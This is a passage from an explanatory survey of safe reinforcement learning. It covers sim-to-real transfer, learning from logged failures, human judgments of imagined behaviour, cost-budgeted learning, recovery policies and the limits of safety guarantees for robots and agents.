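A simulator's errors can make a dangerous action look safe. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the agent may learn a stride that slips on the real floor. Designers often guard against this with domain randomization, which means varying friction, weight and other properties between simulations so that the policy has to work under many slightly different conditions. But a policy can do well on average across those conditions and still be unsafe in the real world.

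As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a penalty where the simulations disagree. From the same state, they try the same action in several simulators with different settings and compare the predicted next states. The agent trains with the cost

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

where *c* is the ordinary cost of unsafe behaviour, *v* is the total variance of the predicted next states, and λ sets the level of caution. The agent must keep its expected total cost within a cost budget, the largest expected amount of harm that the designers allow. If small changes in friction decide whether a stride ends in a fall, *v* is large and the agent learns to avoid that stride even if it usually works.

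The team trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a Go1 entirely in simulation, then tested them on the real machines. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within their cost budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within budget on both. On the Go1, policies from another method, RAMU, used with its default settings, completed about 12 per cent of their trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial.

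Each Go1 policy had ten trials. Ten trials without a fall show with 95 per cent confidence only that a policy's fall rate is below about 26 per cent, so SPiDR's policies might still fall occasionally in longer use.

On one graphics processor, As and colleagues could run 5 million training steps in less than an hour, while a real robot making 20 decisions a second would need almost three days.

SPiDR's proof assumes that the real machine behaves enough like the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the play in a gearbox, they may all make the same wrong prediction. But the method can tolerate some missing effects. In a separate race-car test, run entirely in simulation, the training simulators lacked some of the physics used in the test, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within its budget.

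Engineers can use data from the real robot to correct a simulator, but this may not work for movements that fail. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that the humanoid robot Digit fell whenever the researchers told it to walk backwards. They therefore had no data on successful backward walking, and their method could not find simulator settings that reproduced the falls. A robot that has lost its balance can fall in many ways, which makes its falls hard to match.

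A simulator can help check a policy's movements even after training. *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026) describes a system that turns written instructions into movements for a humanoid robot and simulates each movement first. The team ran 177 approved movements on the real robot and reported no falls. They also tried two kneeling movements that the system had refused, and the robot failed to recover from either.

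### Testing a new policy on old records

Designers may already have a safe policy running on the real machine and want to replace it with a better one from a simulator. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, test the new policy on the old policy's records before it runs on the machine. Their method, Dejavu, weights the recorded actions by importance sampling.

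For example, if the old policy takes a long stride 20 per cent of the time and the new one 40 per cent, each recorded long stride counts double. These weights multiply from step to step, so a sequence of ten long strides counts 1,024 times. The more the two policies differ, the more records the test needs.

Dejavu uses the weighted records to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's expected cost, and approves the policy only if that limit is within the cost budget. Repeated tests would give an unsafe policy more chances to pass by luck, so the method divides a fixed total error probability among all its tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the fixed total, however many tests are run.

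This guarantee holds regardless of the simulator's quality, although a poor simulator may produce policies that need more records to pass. The guarantee requires an initial safe policy and a known limit on the weights. It limits only the expected cost, so some unsafe events can still happen. Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu only in simulation, using deliberately inaccurate simulators for training.

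### Learning from logged failures

Offline reinforcement learning uses records to learn a policy or a set of values without new experience. Suppose a new agent in the corridor example receives the records of another agent that used full replay and failed 16 times. Those records cover all 20 actions, so the new agent can replay them and never enter the corridor. If the records covered only the first action in each state, the other 15 actions would still have a value of zero, and replay could not carry the penalty back to the junction.

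The agent therefore benefits most from records that include many different mistakes. Doctors can't try harmful treatments to fill gaps in the records, but they may have already recorded enough bad outcomes to show which treatments to avoid.

Fatemi and colleagues looked for dead ends in the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 44 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to describe the patient's condition. They grouped the treatments into 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

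One neural network learned the auxiliary values from secure exploration, with death as the failure state. A second network, trained with a reward of +1 for recovery, estimated the best chance of recovery. A low value from both suggests a dead end. Because deaths were rare in the data, every training batch of 64 steps included two from a separate store of patients' last steps before death.

The treatment with the highest estimated value may be one that doctors rarely used, so Fatemi and colleagues judged each state by the median value of its treatments instead of the highest. They raised a red flag when this median was below −0.25 on the first network and below 0.75 on the second. A true dead end would have a value of −1 on the first network, so a red flag means a high estimated risk of death, not certain death.

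The method was tested on 2,942 patients whose records had not been used for training, including 282 who died. For the patients who died, it flagged as harmful more than 12 per cent of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. About a third of these patients stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of the survivors.

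Fatemi and colleagues also estimated that 2.7 per cent of the patients who died had entered a dead end up to 48 hours earlier, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent. If those rates apply to the whole test group, they flagged about eight patients who died and wrongly flagged about five who survived, since by definition a patient in a dead end cannot survive.

The researchers then compared 77 flagged patients who survived with 74 flagged patients who died. The estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, when treatments with better estimated values were available. Until then, survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure. Fatemi and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of treatment may have mattered.

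But the records can't show what would have happened with a different treatment. Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a drug can appear harmful because the people who received it were already dying. The organ-failure score may not capture everything the doctors noticed. Some recorded "deaths" were also points where care ended, for example because a patient asked to stop treatment.

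Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on another hospital's records or ask doctors to review the treatments it advised against. They present the method as a way to warn doctors about possible risks and say that it should not be the only basis for withholding treatment.

### Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

With a good enough model, a person can point out a failure before it happens anywhere. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which shows people imagined sequences of states and asks them to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A second network learns to predict these labels, and the agent uses it to plan.

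The method chooses sequences that are likely to be informative, including some for which the label network's predictions are uncertain and others unlike anything the person has seen. It also shows the person sequences with very high predicted rewards, which can expose behaviour that the network wrongly labels as good, and sequences with very low predicted rewards, which provide more examples of danger.

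In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. During training it started far from the trap, so agents that learned only from real movements rarely encountered it. When the researchers moved the starting point close to the trap, those agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST's training had included imagined visits to the trap, and its agent never entered it.

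In these experiments, a program replaced the human judge, and the model of the environment came from random exploration, which could itself enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues argue that designers can reuse the model for many tasks, so any failures during exploration need to happen only once.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced both with people. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty people spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and the agent learned its model from their recordings. Two rounds of judging imagined clips took another 10 hours. For each clip, the judges drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and became negative near the edge.

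The agent then planned by simulating 128 random sequences of 100 steps and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward. It carried out the first 50 steps of that sequence and planned again. A model-free agent fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. Across different arena sizes, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and the only ones during training were mistakes by the people exploring the arena. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the model-free agent collected all three.

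Rahtz and colleagues also trained a version after removing every recording that included a failure, so its model had no examples of falls. Its safety hardly changed. People could still mark the area near the edge as bad, so the agent could learn to turn back before reaching states that were missing from the model's training data.

This may not work if there is no warning before a failure. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where opening the gripper turns a safe state into a disaster almost instantly. The judges must also be able to recognise danger, and few people can safely explore some tasks, such as flying a helicopter. This experiment took 170 hours of work, far more than the four hours of supervision that Saunders and colleagues needed for Pong.

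### Hazard knowledge in pretrained models

A large model trained on text, images or robot data may have learned about a hazard, such as the risk of electric shock from a wet mop, before it controls a particular machine. To prevent the first failure, it must recognise the hazard in a new situation and choose an action that avoids it.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested language-model agents that received predictions about the results of their proposed actions. Giving the predictions more influence did not consistently make the agents safer. Using them to restrict the agents' actions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments. This approach could also reduce the number of completed tasks and required much more computation.

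Robot policies that combine vision and language have had more success with added protection. *SafeLoop* (2026) trained a separate system in simulation to decide when a robot should return to an earlier safe position and try again. In 25 attempts each at folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer, the system reduced hazards by about 78 per cent on average without lowering the success rate. But its risk predictor had also trained on labelled real-world images, so the result doesn't show how many hazards the pretrained policy could avoid by itself.

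In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents designed robots and tested them in simulation before anyone tried the designs on a real course. On the first two levels, 67 per cent of the designs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that passed in simulation also crossed the real course. After one round of feedback from the real failures, the share rose to 83 per cent. The experiment measured whether robots completed the course, not whether they avoided danger, but it shows that a capable model can still need a real failure to find its mistake.

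A pretrained model can also write down lessons from one attempt for use in another. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), an AI agent practises a task in simulation and notes what caused its failures and which actions to avoid. It gives these notes to a new agent that controls the real robot. The new agent must locate the objects again from its own camera images because their simulated positions may be wrong. A separate safety system blocks movements outside set limits.

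Designers can use a pretrained model instead of a person to judge danger. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes VL-SAFE, a driving system that trains its world model with safety scores from a vision-language model. The survey also warns that vision-language models can perceive objects that aren't there, and that a policy trained on a world model's output can inherit its errors.

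## Guarding the agent while it learns

An agent that has learned about a hazard from a model, a record or a person can still enter it, for example because a risky shortcut earns more reward than the penalty takes away. Designers can set a limit on the total harm the agent may cause, or add a guard that overrides its actions when it gets close to danger. With a limit, the agent usually still has to fail before it learns to stay within it. A guard can prevent even the first failure, but only if its designers already know enough about the danger.

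### Learning within a cost budget

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward. On each step the agent receives a reward *r* and a cost *c*, which might be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The designers set a cost budget *d*, and the agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\ E_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

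Designers then don't have to guess how large a penalty will stop the robot from falling without making it stand still. But the budget limits only an average, so if γ is 1, a budget of 0.05 falls per episode allows 50,000 falls in a million episodes.

Many methods solve this problem by turning the cost back into a penalty. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, and adjusts the weight λ as it learns:

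$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(C - d)\right)$$

Here *C* is the cost the agent has measured in recent episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. If λ starts too low, it can rise only when the agent exceeds its cost limit, so the agent has to violate the constraint before λ reaches the right value.

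Suppose a fast gait always ends in a fall but earns 1 more reward per episode than a slow, safe gait. The budget is 0.05 falls per episode, the penalty per fall λ starts at 0, and its step size α is 0.1. The agent prefers the fast gait until λ passes 1, and each fall raises λ by 0.095, so it falls 11 times before it slows down. Each safe episode then lowers λ by 0.005, and after about ten of them the agent prefers the fast gait again. In the long run it falls once every 20 episodes, which matches its budget. Designers could prevent the early falls by starting λ above 1, but they would have to know the right value.

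This agent switches gaits as soon as λ passes 1. Real agents respond more slowly, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this delay causes swings between violations and excessive caution. Some researchers use controllers from engineering to adjust λ more smoothly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compared three ways of adjusting λ on CarButton, a simulated driving task. Agents violated the constraint during about 90 per cent of training with the basic update, 85 per cent with a standard engineering controller, and 50 per cent with the paper's own controller.

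A test of the finished policy would miss these violations. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks, therefore measured them during training as well. They gave each agent 500 million steps and a budget of 25 per episode, then calculated

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\left(C(t) - d,\ 0\right) dt$$

where *C(t)* is the cost per episode after *t* steps, and training runs from *T₀* to *T₁*. A value of 0.5 means that the agent's cost exceeded the budget by an average of half the budget over the whole of training.

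In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four methods ended within the budget, but three exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, increases a penalty when costs are too high, and its average overshoot was more than the entire budget. In the final tests, across 24 combinations of task and difficulty, P3O earned the highest reward of any safe method eight times, more often than any other method.

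An agent may also never learn to stay within its budget. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) gave two constrained methods a budget of 0.05 falls per episode. With either method, a simple simulated runner fell fewer than 20 times on average during training. But a simulated Go1 trained with CPO, one of the two methods, still fell 0.96 times per episode at the end, 19 times its budget. It fell about 37,000 times during training, compared with about 17,000 times with ordinary PPO, which had no budget.

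A guard changes the agent's action instead of its reward. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared the two approaches in control tasks. When a check predicted a violation, one agent had its action replaced and the other received only a penalty. The agent with replaced actions had no violations, by design. In the quadrotor drone task, the penalised agent had a violation rate of 35 per cent, which rose to 59 per cent by the end of training.

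### Restricting the actions by hand

The simplest guard is a set of actions that excludes most of the dangerous ones. Singh, Barto and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1993), tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal quickly without touching the walls. They first calculated two safe policies from a map of the obstacles. One steers the robot directly away from walls, and the other steers it parallel to them. The agent could choose only how to mix them:

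$$a = (1 - k(s))\,\pi_D(s) + k(s)\,\pi_N(s), \qquad 0 \le k(s) \le 1$$

Here *π_D* steers away from walls, *π_N* steers parallel to them, and Q-learning finds the best *k* for each state. Since neither policy steers toward a wall, their mixture doesn't either, and the agent can try different values of *k* without hitting a wall.

In an environment with two rooms and a corridor, the restricted agent learned as much in 100 trials as an agent that controlled the robot's acceleration directly learned in more than 20,000. The agent with direct control hit the walls more than 200 times, but its final route was 6 per cent better because the restricted agent could not choose every possible movement.

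The guarantee applies to a robot that can change direction instantly, but the simulated robot had limited acceleration, so it could drift into a wall while trying to turn away. Singh and colleagues say the method still reduces this risk. The method also requires a complete map, whereas Smith and colleagues' limit on the Go1's movements required only a normal standing pose.

### Estimating the risk of an action

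When designers can't say which actions are dangerous, the agent can learn to estimate the risk with a safety critic. This second network predicts the chance of failure at some point after an action, much like the auxiliary values in secure exploration. The agent can then reject actions whose predicted risk is too high.

Daneshmand and colleagues describe two earlier systems of this kind. In one, by Thananjeyan and others, a recovery policy takes over when the critic's estimate passes a threshold. In the other, by Eysenbach and others, the agent learns to return to its starting position while it learns the task. It abandons an attempt when it predicts it will soon be unable to return.

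A safety critic can need less knowledge from designers than a map does, but it must learn from failures. Smith and colleagues' fall predictor learned too slowly to prevent early falls. Designers can train a critic beforehand on failures from records or a simulator. They must also choose the level of predicted risk above which the agent rejects an action. If this threshold is too high, the agent fails more often, and if it is too low, the agent may reject actions it needs to learn the task.

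### Recovery policies

A recovery policy needs only to bring the agent back to safety, so it can be much simpler than a policy for the whole task. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, explains how Google used one to protect a four-legged robot. The team defined a "safety trigger set" of danger states in which the robot was close to falling but could still recover, for example because its body was too low or tilted too far. When the robot entered one of these states, the recovery policy took over. An approximate model of the robot then predicted its next movements, and the learning policy got control back only if all the predicted states were safe.

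The robot fell only four times, all while learning to balance on two legs. When it was learning an energy-saving gait, the recovery policy was active about 20 per cent of the time at first, but this dropped to nearly zero as the robot improved. In the balancing task, the figure dropped only from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent, so the robot still relied on the recovery policy most of the time.

These results took a lot of preparation. The team trained the recovery policy separately, trained the balancing policy in simulation first, and adjusted the trigger set on the real robot while the robot followed a random policy. They also penalised the learning policy whenever the recovery policy took over, so the agent could learn to avoid danger states without falling.

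A count of an agent's failures can leave out those that happened while its recovery policy was being trained. Daneshmand and colleagues trained recovery policies to stand and regain balance, then used them to protect three simulated robots. The table compares these robots' falls with those under ordinary PPO, averaged over ten runs. The last column also includes falls during the recovery policy's training.

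| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

Engineers can train the recovery policy in a simulator, where those earlier falls cause no damage, and reuse it for many tasks. But an agent that had to learn both policies on a real robot would get only the smaller reductions.

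The recovery policy must also work most of the time. The one for the Ant robot succeeded in only 70 to 91 per cent of tests. With this policy, two earlier methods of learning from recoveries each led to more than 50,000 falls, well above the total for ordinary PPO. The agents kept entering danger states because they relied on a recovery policy that often failed. With an even weaker recovery policy on another robot, the agent fell about three times as often as with PPO and did not learn the task.

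PPO normally assumes that the agent chose every action, so SafeExplorer leaves the recovery policy's actions out of the policy update, although it still counts their results when judging the agent's earlier choices. It also trains the agent to imitate the recovery policy, but only when the recovery succeeded. When the researchers switched off Ant's recovery policy after training, the agent fell 90 times on average in tests, compared with 939 for PPO. On the Go1, the recovery policy was still active on about 5 per cent of steps at the end of training, and Daneshmand and colleagues recommend keeping it permanently.

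### Expanding a safe region

An agent can also start in a small area that its designers know is safe and expand it gradually. Suppose a rover must keep a safety score above zero, and its designers know that the score changes by at most 2 per metre. If the score is 6 at the starting point, every point less than 3 metres away is safe. If the rover drives almost that far and measures a score of 5, every point less than 2.5 metres from its new position is also safe. The rover can find the boundary this way without entering an unsafe place.

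The rover's safety depends on the assumed rate of change. If the designers assume that the score changes by at most 1 per metre when it can change faster, the rover treats points up to 6 metres away as safe, and some of them may not be. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) tested a related method on a simulated ground robot with uncertain movements. The method greatly reduced safety violations, and the remaining ones came mainly from poor settings in the statistical model that predicted which places were safe. The rover also can't cross an unsafe strip to reach a safe area on the other side, so it may never find the best route.

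Many such methods explore the boundary first and learn the task later. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent spends time on exploration that may not help with its task, and may perform badly throughout. The paper's method, SOOPER, expands a set of safe policies instead of a safe region, while learning the task.

### How SOOPER decides when to step in

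SOOPER starts with a fallback policy that is safe but may perform poorly. Designers can train this policy in an inaccurate simulator or from old records, as long as it is cautious enough to stay within the cost budget on the real machine. The agent trains several neural networks to predict the results of its actions and treats disagreement among their predictions as uncertainty.

Before each action, the agent estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy:

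$$Q_n(s,a) = E_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left( c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, \lVert \sigma_n(s_t,a_t) \rVert \right)\right]$$

Here *π̂* is the fallback policy, *σₙ* is the model's uncertainty in episode *n*, and λ sets the level of caution. An action with an uncertain outcome therefore looks more costly, even if the model predicts no harm. The agent takes the action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d$$

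where *c* with the subscript *<t* is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 1, the agent has already incurred a cost of 0.3, and discounting is small enough to ignore. An action with a predicted cost of 0.4 and an uncertainty penalty of 0.2 brings the total to 0.9, so the agent can take it. If the penalty were 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and the fallback policy would take over. After the agent has gathered more data nearby, the penalty may shrink enough to allow the same action.

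The agent trains its own policy in episodes simulated by the model. An episode ends whenever the fallback policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback if it can safely earn more. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which helps it find new safe behaviour. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs in both tasks they tested, because it got no feedback about triggering the fallback.

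### What SOOPER's safety theorem covers

Wendl and colleagues' safety theorem states that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. It assumes that:

- random disturbances follow a normal distribution,
- the machine's behaviour changes smoothly, within known limits,
- the true behaviour always lies within the model's error range, and
- the fallback policy is safe under every model that seems plausible at the start.

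The theorem concerns expected cost, so it doesn't rule out individual collisions. The proof also appears to have a gap, though only when outcomes are random. The switching rule counts harm that has already happened, but not risks that the agent has taken and survived. Suppose a collision costs 1, the budget is 0.05, and each step along a ledge carries a 1 per cent risk of collision. The fallback policy can always step away safely. Until the agent collides, its cost so far is 0 and its predicted cost is only 0.01, so the rule lets it continue. Over 100 steps, its chance of a collision is 63 per cent, which makes its expected cost 0.63, far above the budget.

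The experimental results don't depend on the proof. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking, balancing a pole and driving a race car. They trained the fallback policies in simulators with different physics, using SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between simulators. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as any rival that stayed within budget. Adding random noise of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1 did not make it unsafe. But these costs are averages over 128 attempts, so single attempts could have exceeded the budget.

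The team then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for little. In five separate training runs, the car stayed within its cost budget and ended with about twice the reward of its original policy. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the fallback policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of in a simulator, and the car again improved while staying within the budget.

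### What "zero violation" allows

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) present another method, with a stronger-sounding guarantee, in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents that must balance several goals, such as speed and energy use, while staying within safety limits. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses during learning has "zero constraint violation". The proof applies to tasks with a finite number of states and actions.

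Zero violation here means that a policy's expected cost is within the limit, not that nothing harmful happens. At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses at random between a known safe policy and a new candidate. It picks the safe one with probability

$$\psi = \frac{C - d}{C - c_0}$$

where *C* is the highest cost the candidate might have, *d* is the limit and *c₀* is the safe policy's cost. If the candidate is certain to be within the limit, ψ is 0.

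Suppose the limit is 1, the safe policy has a cost of 0.5 and the candidate's cost might be as high as 3. The algorithm then uses the safe policy 80 per cent of the time, and the average cost is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. But in one episode out of five, the agent follows the candidate, whose cost might be three times the limit. In the first episode, the candidate acts at random. Even if its cost could be as high as 10, the algorithm chooses it about 5 per cent of the time.

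SOOPER can step in during an episode, whereas Li and colleagues' algorithm follows its chosen policy to the end. But their algorithm limits the expected cost of the whole episode, so small risks can't accumulate unnoticed as they can on the ledge.

The guarantee also depends on what the designers know. If they know a safe policy but not its exact cost, the agent first runs that policy repeatedly to estimate the cost, which is safe. If they know only that some safe policy exists, the agent has to search for one first, and it can exceed the limits during this phase. The total violation is "constant", meaning that it stops growing once the phase ends.

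The constant can be very large. If the limit applies to the total cost of an episode, the bound on the length of the phase grows with

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 A}{\varrho^2}$$

where *H* is the number of steps per episode, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions, and ϱ (rho) the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limits. With 10 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a margin of 0.5, this comes to 16 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The search may end much sooner in practice, but nothing in the guarantee prevents the agent from failing during it.

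### What guards cost and how they can help

A guard protects only against hazards that its designers or its model can represent. A recovery policy that watches a robot's height and tilt would not have noticed the wear in LEO's gears. SOOPER's fallback policy could also be unsafe if every simulator used to train it left out the same effect. The human-trained blocker in the Atari experiments similarly could not stop all the varied failures in Road Runner.

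Caution can also reduce what the agent achieves. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, the method that most often stayed within its budget did not reach high rewards. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered its reward much more than loosening the budget to 35 raised it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful, and recommends reporting both the number of collisions and how often the fallback takes over.

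A fallback that interrupts too often also slows learning, because the agent gets less practice at the task. Wendl and colleagues tested this by halving the radius of the goal in a navigation task. One agent started with a policy trained on the larger goal and had a guard that braked in dangerous situations. This agent stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which started with the same policy and also used that policy as the fallback.

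Wendl and colleagues conclude that a guard can guide exploration as well as limit it. When SOOPER's fallback policy takes over, it keeps moving toward the goal, so the agent still collects useful data. Singh and colleagues' restricted agent learned about 200 times faster than the unrestricted one because it had fewer bad options to try. On Ant, SafeExplorer's agent earned about ten times as much reward as PPO's agent, which kept falling and ending its episodes early.

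But a safe fallback is not always enough. In the test with the smaller goal, Wendl and colleagues also tried SOOPER with the old policy as a fallback but had the agent learn its own policy from scratch. The agent did not learn the task within 200 episodes.
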